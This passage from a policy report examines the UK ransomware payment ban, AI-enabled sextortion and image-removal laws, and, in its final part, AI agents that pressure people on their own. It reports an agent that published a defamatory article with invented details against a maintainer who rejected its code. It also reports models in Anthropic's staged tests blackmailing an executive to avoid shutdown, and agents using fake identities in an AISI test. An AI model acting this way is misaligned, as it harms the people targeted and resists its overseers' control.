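The bottom row shows why officials repeat that payment guarantees nothing. If victims believe this, a modest fine is enough to deter them from paying. The AI agent in Sysdig's case never saved the key, so its victim could not have bought it. But an extortion gang that depends on repeat business has a reason to restore data reliably, and its victims will be harder to deter.

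The calculation treats a hospital like a person spending their own money. But a fine on a public hospital returns public money to the government and leaves less for patients. Some respondents to the consultation therefore suggested penalties for the senior managers who decide to pay. A manager who might lose her job or face prosecution has a stronger personal reason to refuse, although patients bear much of the harm when she does.

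Many public bodies will probably obey the ban without making this calculation. A council's finance officer is unlikely to approve an unlawful transfer that an auditor will later examine. Private infrastructure companies have more ways to hide a payment, so the size of the fine and the chance of discovery matter more for them.

### What attackers would notice

In the same invented case, if 30% of hospitals pay a demand of £500,000, the attacker receives an average of £150,000 per attack. If the ban reduces the payment rate to 3%, the average falls to £15,000, and an attack that costs £20,000 loses money. But if AI cuts the cost to £2,000, the attack still earns £13,000, leaving aside the risk of prosecution. The payment rate at which attacks break even falls from 4% to 0.4%, so the ban would need nearly perfect compliance to make the cheaper attacks unprofitable. An attacker who can choose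 targets would still do better to attack a company that is free to pay.

To be deterred, attackers also have to know whom the ban covers. Hospitals and schools are easy to recognise, but it may be less obvious whether the ban covers a private company that runs part of the transport or energy network. The government will privately tell infrastructure companies that they are covered, but for security reasons it will not publish a full list. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who could not tell whether a victim was allowed to pay, a government spokesperson did not respond. Attackers might find out by using an AI model to search a company's stolen files, but only after the break-in.

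Suppose attackers cannot tell which companies the ban covers, and a tenth of the companies they attack are covered. Even if every covered company stops paying, the overall payment rate falls only from 30% to 27%. The covered companies bear all the losses from refusing to pay, while every company shares the small deterrent effect.

Exemptions create another problem. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the ban would have exemptions for national security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*. The Cabinet Office did not mention any in its announcement a year later. Respondents to the consultation were almost evenly split, with 43% for exemptions and 40% against. Supporters of exemptions wanted them for cases where refusing to pay would threaten lives or essential services.

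An exemption for such cases could save a patient whose hospital has no other way to recover. Attackers would also learn that they can still get paid if they cause enough danger. One respondent proposed a compromise that would require a senior official outside the victim organisation to approve each exception. This would make payment less likely than if a desperate hospital could exempt itself, but the official would face the same pressure as the hospital.

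### Earlier bans in the United States and Italy

North Carolina banned ransom payments by state agencies and local governments in 2021. It also forbids them to communicate with an attacker who has encrypted their data and offers to unlock it for a ransom. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022. North Carolina's prohibition refers to encrypted data, so it appears not to cover attacks that only steal data. Florida's definition of a ransomware incident also includes demands for payment to prevent the publication of data.

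These laws have not stopped attacks. In 2024 a gang called RansomHub attacked Florida's health department and published stolen data when the state did not pay. The ban may have worked as intended, because the gang received nothing, but the people whose records the gang published still suffered. We cannot tell from one case how many attacks the law prevented. A better test would compare attacks on public bodies in the two states with attacks in similar states, before and after the bans. This would require complete records, but many victims keep attacks secret.

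A 1991 Italian law required prosecutors to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's close family so that relatives could not raise a ransom. Unlike the threat of a fine, a freeze also keeps relatives who are willing to break the law from spending the money they have in the bank. The nearest equivalent for ransomware would be a duty on banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to stop payments. The Home Office has been discussing with the finance sector who would be liable for processing an illegal payment.

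Kidnapping for ransom became rare in Italy, but it had peaked in the late 1970s and was already much less common by 1991. Comparing the years before and after the law would therefore credit the law with part of a decline that had already begun. Families could also get around the law by borrowing from friends or not telling the police. Because the law gave them a reason to hide kidnappings, official figures may leave out some that happened after it passed.

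### Evidence from hostage-taking

Some governments refuse all concessions to terrorists who take hostages, while others pay or let companies pay, so researchers can compare the effects of these policies. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler grouped countries by how often they made concessions and modelled how the number of kidnappings changed over time. They estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries.

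*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the think tank New America, compared the fates of hostages from different Western countries. It found no clear evidence that the American policy of refusing concessions protected Americans from kidnapping. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, about four fifths of Europeans went free, compared with a quarter of Americans.

Neither study assigned policies at random, so other differences may explain the results. Countries that pay may have more aid workers and tourists in dangerous places, and some groups may kill Americans for political reasons whatever the US government offers. The two findings are also compatible, because concessions can save a current hostage and still encourage kidnappers to take more.

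Refusing to pay should deter ransomware gangs more than kidnappers, because most gangs want money and have little reason to attack an organisation that will never pay. But kidnappers choose a particular person and usually learn the victim's nationality, while many hackers break into whatever vulnerable system they find, so a policy of refusal may have less effect on whom they attack.

### What practitioners expect in Britain

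Help Net Security describes a workshop that the defence think tank RUSI held in early 2025 with 38 participants. Most were senior people from industry, including security chiefs at infrastructure companies, incident responders, insurers and lawyers. Regulators and officials also attended. Some participants thought the ban was unlikely to reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunistic and do not specifically target Britain. They also estimated that British victims make up only a single-digit percentage of ransomware victims worldwide.

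This is expert opinion, not a measurement of a ban's effects. Some participants may have had a professional interest in the outcome, since insurers and incident responders help clients decide whether to pay. But the point about Britain's share can be checked with arithmetic. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware gangs received about $820 million in 2025. If British victims accounted for 9% of that, they paid roughly $74 million. The ban covers only some of those victims, so the gangs would lose less than that even if every covered victim complied.

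The ban could help British hospitals if gangs learned to avoid them, even if it reduced the gangs' worldwide income only slightly. In the consultation, 79% of respondents from the public sector and infrastructure expected the ban to deter attacks on the bodies it covers, compared with 54% of other respondents.

### Payments were already falling

Ransom payments fell in both 2024 and 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported by Help Net Security. Fewer than 30% of victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record. No British ban was in force in either year, and the bans in North Carolina and Florida cover too few organisations to explain a worldwide decline.

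Several other things could have caused the fall in payments. More victims may keep backups that let them restore their systems. Police have disrupted gangs and released tools that unlock files. Victims may also have learned that criminals don't always delete stolen data as promised. If payments fall again after Britain introduces its ban, ministers will be tempted to credit the ban, even though these other causes might have produced the fall anyway.

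Chainalysis can count only payments to cryptocurrency addresses that it has linked to attackers, so its total may rise as it identifies more addresses. Payment rates from surveys can vary widely, depending on which companies answer and what counts as an attack. In a speech carried by Westminster Brief, an MP cited a 2024 report by the data security company Cohesity, which found that 59% of targeted companies had paid, at an average cost of £870,000. The gap between 59% and 30% therefore does not show that payment rates halved in a year.

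Researchers could compare organisations that the ban covers with those that it does not. Displacement, in which attackers switch to organisations outside the ban, would distort this comparison. Suppose that attacks on hospitals fall from 100 to 70 a year while attacks on private companies rise from 1,000 to 1,030. The comparison would make the ban look very successful, even though the total would still be 1,100.

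Jarvis admits that the government lacks a full picture of ransomware in Britain, and the new reporting duty would eventually help to provide one. At first, though, it would make the effect of the ban harder to see. If the duty and the ban begin together, recorded attacks could triple simply because companies must now report them. Starting the duty a year or two before the ban would give researchers a baseline, but it would also delay any benefit of the ban.

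### Secret payments, intermediaries and foreign parents

A victim that wants to pay despite a ban can do so secretly. The attacker has no reason to tell the police, and the victim may prefer silence anyway. Several respondents to the consultation warned that heavy penalties would also discourage organisations that had paid unlawfully from reporting the attack. Police would then lose the cryptocurrency address and messages that might have helped them find the gang.

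Intermediaries can disguise ransom payments. A company might hire a firm to recover its data for a fixed fee, and the firm might secretly pay the attacker out of that fee. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2019 that two American data recovery firms had often done this while advertising their own technical methods. A ban therefore has to cover people who arrange payments on a victim's behalf, and investigators need to find out how a recovery firm got the data back.

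A multinational company could also pay from abroad. If attackers locked the systems of a British power station owned by a French group, the parent company could pay from a French bank account without involving its British staff. Respondents asked whether the ban would cover such payments, and the government has not settled the question. The law firm Goodwin points out in an article on Mondaq that the government promised to explain the ban's scope but did not directly address its effect abroad. Britain could make the power station's operator responsible for any payment made for its benefit, but getting records from the parent or enforcing a fine against it would be harder.

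### Displacement to companies outside the ban

James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that gangs were likely to switch to organisations the ban does not cover, and that many public bodies already had policies against paying. If he is right, the ban will change little for public bodies and will expose private companies to more attacks. OPSWAT sells security products to such companies, so it could gain from this concern.

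The objection that the ban will push attackers toward other companies does not fit well with the claim that attackers are mostly opportunistic. Attackers who take whatever system they can break into will not avoid hospitals because of the ban, so they will not move to other companies either. Only attackers who choose their victims carefully could switch from one to the other. Gangs probably include both kinds, and some may break in at random and then decide which victims deserve the most effort, a decision that AI makes easier.

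Suppliers are the clearest case of displacement. An attacker who cannot get money from a hospital might get it from a company the hospital depends on. In June 2024 attackers hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other pathology services for the NHS. The attack disrupted five NHS trusts, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death, according to the ministerial statement *Cyber Security and Resilience* (UK Parliament, 2025).

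In the consultation, 62% of respondents wanted the ban to include suppliers to the public sector and critical infrastructure, and 27% did not. Including them would close a gap, but large public bodies have thousands of suppliers, many of them small firms that could not survive weeks without their systems. The government had not announced a decision on suppliers by early December 2026.

A ban on all payments would cover every British company, so attackers could not switch to ones still allowed to pay. They could still turn to other countries. A quarter of respondents favoured this ban, and another quarter wanted a wider ban that stopped short of the whole economy. An economy-wide ban would make it more predictable that victims would refuse to pay, but it would also force some small businesses to close when a payment might have saved them.

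Thresholds have a similar effect. One organisation warned in the consultation that criminals would adjust their demands to stay below any threshold and make up the lost income with more frequent attacks. This strategy becomes more practical as attacks get cheaper.

### Do bans punish victims?

Neilson argues that the ban either turns desperate victims into criminals or subjects those who obey it to long and costly disruption. The disruption can also harm people who had no part in the decision, such as patients whose operations a hospital has to cancel. Critics find it unfair for the state to threaten victims with penalties after failing to stop the attacker.

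One reply is that paying a ransom also harms other people. The gang can use the money to attack the next hospital, so the victim that pays passes part of its loss to somebody else. For this reason, the law often restricts what people may do in an emergency. For example, a farmer whose fields are flooding may not simply break a wall and send the water into the neighbouring village.

Supporters can also argue that a ban protects managers from pressure. An attacker who threatens to release patients' records can tell a hospital's director that every hour of delay is her fault. If the law forbids payment, she can answer that the decision is not hers. This helps only if attackers believe her, which is another reason secret payments and generous exemptions weaken a ban.

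Neither reply removes the harm victims may suffer by refusing to pay, so the fairness of a ban depends partly on what the state does for those who comply. In the consultation, 79% of respondents said tailored help after an attack would aid compliance. The government has announced £90 million of support alongside the ban, but described it as investment for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which will remain free to pay. A separate £154 million in the Budget will strengthen national cyber defences more generally. Hospitals and councils would benefit more directly from money for backups, spare equipment and recovery teams.

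Among respondents, 44% considered civil penalties appropriate and 31% considered criminal penalties appropriate; they could choose both. One suggestion was to let the authority consider the circumstances before imposing any penalty. A hospital that paid in panic and reported it the next morning could then receive a warning, while an infrastructure company that disguised a payment through a recovery firm would face a large fine. This would encourage reporting, but a reputation for leniency would make the ban less of a deterrent.

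### Payments that are already illegal

Even without a ban, some ransom payments are unlawful because financial sanctions forbid paying people and groups that a government has named. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. British and American authorities can fine a company that paid a sanctioned criminal without knowing it, so even companies that the British ban would not cover have a reason to hesitate before paying.

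Victims often cannot tell whether sanctions apply. A gang may use a new name or rent its software to others, and the person who writes the ransom note may be an unknown affiliate of a sanctioned leader. A careful company may therefore refuse to make a lawful payment because it cannot be sure the payment is lawful, while a careless one pays and hopes that nobody investigates.

That hope has been reasonable so far. According to Martin, British authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026. The abandoned duty to notify officials before paying would have made these sanctions much easier to apply, because officials could have compared the attacker's details with police intelligence that no private company has.

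### The international pledge not to pay

In 2021 the United States first convened the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of governments that cooperate against ransomware. In 2023 about 40 members declared that institutions under the authority of their national governments should not pay ransoms, and strongly discouraged everyone else from paying. The declaration is a norm because it creates no offence and no member can fine another for breaking it.

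| | The international pledge | The British ban |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | About 40 | One |
| Who should not pay | National government institutions | The public sector and critical infrastructure |
| Private companies | Discouraged from paying | Infrastructure companies banned, others free to pay |
| Penalty for paying | Criticism from other members | Fines and other penalties |

The pledge covers more countries but far fewer organisations in each. It also changes little for governments that already refused to pay, such as Britain's, which had a longstanding policy against paying. Hospitals, councils and private companies are more likely to have to choose between paying and weeks of disruption, and the pledge does little to change that choice.

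Members cannot easily check whether others keep the pledge, because a ministry that pays a ransom has good reason to hide it. Such a pledge can be weak even when the stakes are public. The G8 governments promised not to pay ransoms for hostages, but Baumann says only two of them kept the promise. National reporting duties would make the pledge easier to monitor if governments shared the results.

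The pledge could still reduce the gangs' income more than any single country could alone. Britain accounts for too few victims to make much difference, but 40 countries acting together might. Members would first have to extend the pledge beyond their own ministries and give it legal force at home.

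## Sexual extortion with fabricated images and the duty to remove them

Sexual extortion, or sextortion, is threatening to release sexual images of someone to get money, more images or sexual acts from them. Offenders used to need a real image, which they usually got by tricking someone into sending it, stealing it or keeping it after a relationship ended. With image generators, they no longer need one. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, which studies online harms, notes that "nudify" apps need only an ordinary photo, such as a headshot or a holiday snap, and take seconds. People who have never posed for an intimate picture can therefore become targets.

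Fabrication also weakens an offender's promise not to share the image after payment. Even an offender who deletes the fake can make another from the same public photo, so paying gives the target almost no protection. A calm target would see this, but many targets are teenagers, and they now have less time to think. Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) quotes an official of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American charity that collects reports of child sexual exploitation. According to the official, blackmailing a child used to take days or even years, but by late 2023 it was becoming much faster.

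### What the official figures count

NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion of children and teenagers in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. NCMEC notes that a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, requires online services to report the enticement of children, which can include sextortion.

The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. It passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC, so adding the two totals would count some cases twice. The category covers people contacted online by offenders who claim to have embarrassing images, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The complaint total does not distinguish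 between real, fabricated and non-existent images.

These figures do not show what share of cases involve AI. The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints of all kinds that mentioned AI, but it treats sextortion separately. According to SecureWorld's *FBI*, the AI count includes only cases in which the victim recognised AI and reported it.

NCMEC's *Spike in Online Crimes Against Children a Wake-Up Call* (2025) reports that financial sextortion reports rose from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025, while reports involving generative AI rose from 6,835 to 440,419. Even if all the 2025 sextortion cases had involved AI, they would make up only about 5% of that period's AI reports. Nearly all the growth in AI reports must therefore concern something other than financial sextortion, such as abuse material that nobody used for a threat.

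The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, also counts material rather than threats. It recorded a 26,385% increase in AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge*. The percentage is large partly because the foundation had found only 13 such videos the year before.

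### The American Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. They make it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a realistic fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child.

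The Act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such images, as The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) notes. If the image is fake, the maximum prison sentence for a threat is 18 months when the victim is an adult and 30 months when the victim is a child. Extortion law already covered demands for money, but the new offence also covers threats meant only to frighten someone, such as those from a former boyfriend who demands nothing.

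Prosecutors still have to identify the offender, who is often abroad and as hard to reach as the data extortionists described earlier. Local police also lack staff. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation (TBI, 2026) had four agents trying to identify and locate more than 150 child victims.

The platform part of the Act avoids this problem because it binds companies with a known address. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to offer a way to request removal. They must delete an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

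The FTC began by sending warning letters to 12 companies that offer AI tools for altering images. The companies appeared to lack a proper removal process, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. A warning letter carries no fine, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know its duties.

### The European ban on image-generating systems

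The European Union has targeted the tools used to make such images. Its earlier rules treated deepfakes indirectly, as matters of privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added an outright ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, with effect from 2 December 2026.

The ban prohibits companies from offering AI systems in the EU that are intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. Companies also break the ban if they offer a general image generator that foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters and abuse detection. Users break it only if they use a system to make such material.

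The ban does not cover merely enhancing an existing intimate photo, so it does not address threats by someone who already has a real one. The AI Act also generally excludes personal, non-professional use, so a schoolboy who makes a fake picture of a classmate would fall under national criminal law instead. By June 2027, a separate EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to share such images or to threaten to share them to coerce someone.

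Fines for violating the EU ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court.

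Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the first afternoon of the EU's ban, according to research for the Green group in the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, a Green member who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Because the count was made so early, it shows how few sites complied voluntarily but doesn't show what enforcement can achieve.

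### The British offences

In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an intimate image without consent or to threaten to do so. The law includes images that only appear to show the victim, and a threat can lead to up to two years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the image exists, so the offence also covers someone who makes a threat before generating the image. A 2025 law made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult or to ask someone else to create one.

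The British government's Crime and Policing Bill proposed up to five years in prison for people who make, possess or supply AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Digital Watch reported that ministers were also legislating against nudification tools and wanted internet providers to block sites that refuse to comply.

The regulator Ofcom fined the operator of one nudification site £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages. It fined the company on that ground because it had no power at that time to punish it simply for offering the tool.

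### Which threats removal weakens

A removal duty can reduce the amount a target would pay, but how much depends on where the offender plans to send the image. In the invented figures below, the offender has a 50% chance of carrying out the threat if the target refuses and a 10% chance if she pays. Paying therefore reduces her expected harm by 40% of the harm she would suffer if the threat were carried out.

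| Threat | Harm without removal | Harm with removal in 48 hours | Most she would pay without removal | Most she would pay with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the image on a large platform | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $400 |
| Send it to her family and employer | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Do both | $7,000 | $5,000 | $2,800 | $2,000 |

If the offender demands $500, the removal duty defeats the threat to post the image publicly but not the threat to send it privately. An offender who understands this will choose the private threat, which requires only a list of the target's relatives and colleagues. Many people make that list public on social media.

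Even on a large platform, removal does not undo all of the harm. Classmates may see and copy an image in the first hour. The platform must delete identical copies that it knows of, but an offender can generate a slightly different picture, and the victim then has to make a new request. She also has to find an image before she can request its removal, and The Legal 500 notes that people often cannot tell whether a deepfake of them exists.

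The legal duty begins only after publication, but two free services can help earlier. NCMEC runs one for minors, also called Take It Down, and adults can use StopNCII.org. Both create a digital fingerprint of an image so that participating platforms can recognise and block it. The target needs a copy of the image to use either service, so neither can help if the offender has described a fake without sending it.

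### Foreign hosts, private messages and local models

Sites with no staff or assets in Europe or America can ignore both removal requests and fines. Only one popular nudification site appeared to have gone offline when the EU ban began, and it was governed by Estonian law, which put it within the EU's reach. Regulators can still make foreign sites harder to find by acting against app stores, search engines and advertisers, which explains why the Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta first. App stores are an important route to users: nudify apps had been downloaded 483 million times by April 2026, according to The Legal 500. Britain plans to go further by having internet providers block sites, although determined users can get around a block.

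Encrypted messaging is harder to regulate because the company that carries a message cannot see the image in it. The company can close an offender's account if a recipient complains, but by then the victim's employer or grandmother has seen the image. A law could require companies to scan images on users' phones before encryption, but that would expose everyone's private messages to inspection to catch a small number of offenders.

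An offender can also run an open-weight image model on his own computer. The EU rules require developers to anticipate misuse that doesn't require significant technical modification, and to correct misuse they learn about where reasonable given how they released the system. But a developer cannot recall model files that people have already downloaded. Safeguards built in before release therefore matter more for such models, although an offender may be able to remove them.

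### Abuse of removal requests

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the Take It Down Act would lead platforms to delete lawful material. The penalties support this concern. If a platform thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being valid, the expected fine for ignoring it is about $2,650, assuming the FTC discovers every breach. Deleting the image costs the platform almost nothing, and the Act protects platforms that delete lawful material in good faith. Someone could therefore use false requests to remove a news photograph or an adult performer's own work. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, claiming that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

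Supporters can reply that the Act covers a narrow kind of image. It does not cover a cruel cartoon of a politician or a fake image of him fully clothed at a party, and anyone requesting a removal must sign the request and state in good faith that the image was published without consent. They can also argue that leaving up a fake nude does more harm than removing a legitimate picture by mistake, because a girl cannot make her classmates forget a fake nude that stayed online for a month, while a photographer can publish the removed picture elsewhere.

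This reply justifies fast removal, but it doesn't justify offering no remedy afterwards. American copyright law also requires platforms to act on complaints, but it lets the person who posted the material contest its removal and sue over knowingly false complaints. The Take It Down Act has no equivalent procedure, though Congress could add one without slowing the initial removal.

### Disbelief and shame

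Removal duties do not cover private threats, whose force depends on how the recipients would react. If people assumed that any nude image of someone they knew was probably fake, an offender would gain less by sending one. If this assumption cut the harm of the private threat in the table above from $4,000 to $1,000, the most the target would pay would drop from $1,600 to $400, and a $500 demand would fail. The same norm would help people whose images are real, because they could plausibly say the images were fake.

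Disbelief does not fully protect victims, however. Classmates may share a picture they know is fake because it still humiliates the girl it shows. In an interview published by the EESC, an EU advisory body, one speaker said that fake images are no less traumatic than real ones, though this was an opinion and not a research finding. Widespread disbelief could also harm victims of real abuse. A woman who reports that her former husband has published genuine recordings of her may find that nobody believes her.

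Reducing shame works differently, by making the target more willing to tell someone. A boy who has already told his parents has less to fear from a message to them, and they can help him refuse. Schools and employers could encourage this by announcing that they will treat anyone who receives such a threat as a crime victim and will not punish them over the image.

Shame also leads some victims to pay for false help. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted Digital Forensics Corporation's business at the request of the FTC (2026). The FTC alleges that the company took more than $60 million from customers over three years, charging sextortion victims between $1,499 and $20,000 for services it often did not deliver, according to Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted*. The company is contesting the case. If the allegations are true, many victims paid for help that they could have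 gotten for free.

There is little evidence that awareness campaigns weaken threats. Police and charities urge victims to come forward, and reports to NCMEC have risen, but the rise could mean that campaigns work, that platforms report more or that offending has increased. A successful campaign should reduce the share of victims who pay, which report totals do not measure. Researchers could survey teenagers in similar schools with and without a campaign, asking whether anyone had threatened them, whom they told and whether they paid.

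## When an AI agent pressures someone without being told to

In the cases described so far, a person decided to threaten someone and used AI to do it. An AI agent can also pressure someone without being asked to. This appears to have happened in February 2026, when an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had refused its code. Criminal law is poorly suited to this because extortion requires a person who intended it.

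### The matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, described the attack in a four-part blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Coding agents had been sending projects like his large numbers of poor contributions, so Matplotlib accepted new code only if a human took part and could show that they understood it.

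The agent, named MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer and set its personality in a text file called SOUL.md. The agent submitted a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the submission. He had reserved the task for newcomers to the project and had spent more time describing it than the change itself would have taken him.

The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. In the article, it claimed that he feared competition and presented invented details as fact. A 2026 post by the software developer Simon Willison, which has the same title as Shambaugh's, quotes the agent's message linking to the article: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent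 later published an apology, but the article stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to the agent's article. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and had to withdraw its piece. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

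### How autonomous the agent was

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs, write a blog about its work and respond to comments. They said they had supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared, and afterwards told the agent only to "act more professional". One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not".

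The personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions included not standing down if the agent was right, not being an "asshole" and not leaking private information. It contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. He found that the article came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. However, no logs of what the operator told the agent are public, and the operator has a reason to play down their role. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this on its own, but noted that an operator could easily prompt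 one to do it.

Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether the operator ordered the article, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is true for the people under attack, but the operator's legal position depends on the answer, because someone who ordered the article intended it.

### Extortion, defamation or neither

The article was a reprisal, because the agent published first and, as far as is known, did not offer to remove it in return for anything. If it had written, "accept my code by Friday or I will publish this", it would have made a threat.

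The distinction is less clear in practice, because coercion does not always need a threat. Both Shambaugh and Willison saw the article as an attempt to force the maintainers to accept the code, and the agent asked for a different decision in its message. But a customer who posts a furious review after a shop refuses a refund may also hope that the shop will relent, and few people would call that extortion. The article could still serve as a warning to other maintainers, who now know what may happen if they refuse an agent's code.

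Defamation, which is roughly publishing a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, fits better. American law generally protects opinions, such as the claim that Shambaugh was insecure, but the invented details might count as defamation. Shambaugh calls the article defamatory, but that is not a court's finding. To sue, he would have to identify the operator. He would also generally have to show some fault on the operator's part, and an operator who never read the article could say they didn't know it was false.

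### Blackmail in staged tests

In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models made threats without being told to. Each model controlled a fictional company's email and could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

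Anthropic called its scenarios contrived. The researchers gave the model a motive for blackmail, a secret to use and few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so these rates do not estimate how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use. The tested models are also old now, and Anthropic has since reported that its Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards never blackmailed anyone in this test. This is encouraging, but developers can train models not to blackmail in a scenario they know, and a model that recognises a famous test may behave differently elsewhere.

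In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in a test used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. Fake identities make pressure more effective because a maintainer who receives complaints from five apparently separate users may think the whole community is against him. They also make it harder to find the agents' operator.

### Why extortion law may not reach anyone

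Suppose that an agent does send a threat, and that its operator did not ask for one. A prosecutor who wants to charge somebody with extortion faces the following difficulties:

1. Extortion requires intent. The prosecutor has to prove that someone meant to gain something by making a threat.
2. The agent wrote the threat, but it is not a legal person, so a court cannot try or punish it.
3. The operator is a legal person, but may have intended only to fix bugs in scientific software.
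4. The company that built the model probably did not know that the operator or the target existed.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that the law can deal with much of this. Courts infer intent from conduct, they say, so legal intent has never been a description of someone's mental state. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. In their view, the law could similarly treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the humans behind it responsible, without making the agent a legal person.

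The comparison with corporations is limited because a court that convicts a company normally relies on what the company's employees knew or wanted. If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, no human knew about the article until the agent had published it. Calling the agent's conduct intentional would then mean punishing the operator for a plan that nobody had, which is hard to justify when the punishment is prison.

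Another approach is to stop looking for intent. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. On this view, the legal test should usually be whether people used these programs reasonably.

### Recklessness and negligence

People act recklessly when they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. Gervais and Nay favour limited use of recklessness and of endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a danger. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had told it to answer comments without asking first, and a prosecutor might call this reckless. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the first article, knowing by then what it could do. The case would be much stronger if the agent had attacked another maintainer during those six days.

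A recklessness standard favours operators who do not monitor their agents. An operator who reads an agent's posts every evening will notice that it is becoming aggressive and is reckless if they do nothing, while one who checks once a month can say that they had no idea. Prosecutors would also need a new offence, because extortion requires intent, not just recklessness.

Negligence avoids this problem because it depends on whether the operator took reasonable care, whatever the operator knew. The target sues for compensation, and the operator does not face prison. But reasonable care is hard to define for a technology this new. OpenClaw had been available for about two weeks, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. The operator had kept the agent on an isolated virtual machine and given it a file with instructions not to leak private information. A court might find that an ordinary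 person could not have foreseen the article. The next operator will find this harder to argue, now that the case is well known.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm an agent causes, however careful the operator was. An invented example shows how this differs from negligence. An agent publishes 200 posts a month. If nobody checks them, there is a 1% chance each month of an attack that costs somebody $10,000, so the expected harm is $100 a month. Checking every post would take $200 worth of the operator's time each month, and the agent's work is worth $50 a month to the operator.

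If courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, the operator is not negligent for skipping the check, because checking costs twice as much as the expected harm. The operator therefore runs the agent and gains $50, while others lose $100. Strict liability makes the operator pay that $100, so the sensible decision is to switch the agent off.

| Rule | Operator's expected cost per month | Does the operator run the agent? |
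|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | Yes |
| Strict liability | $100 | No |
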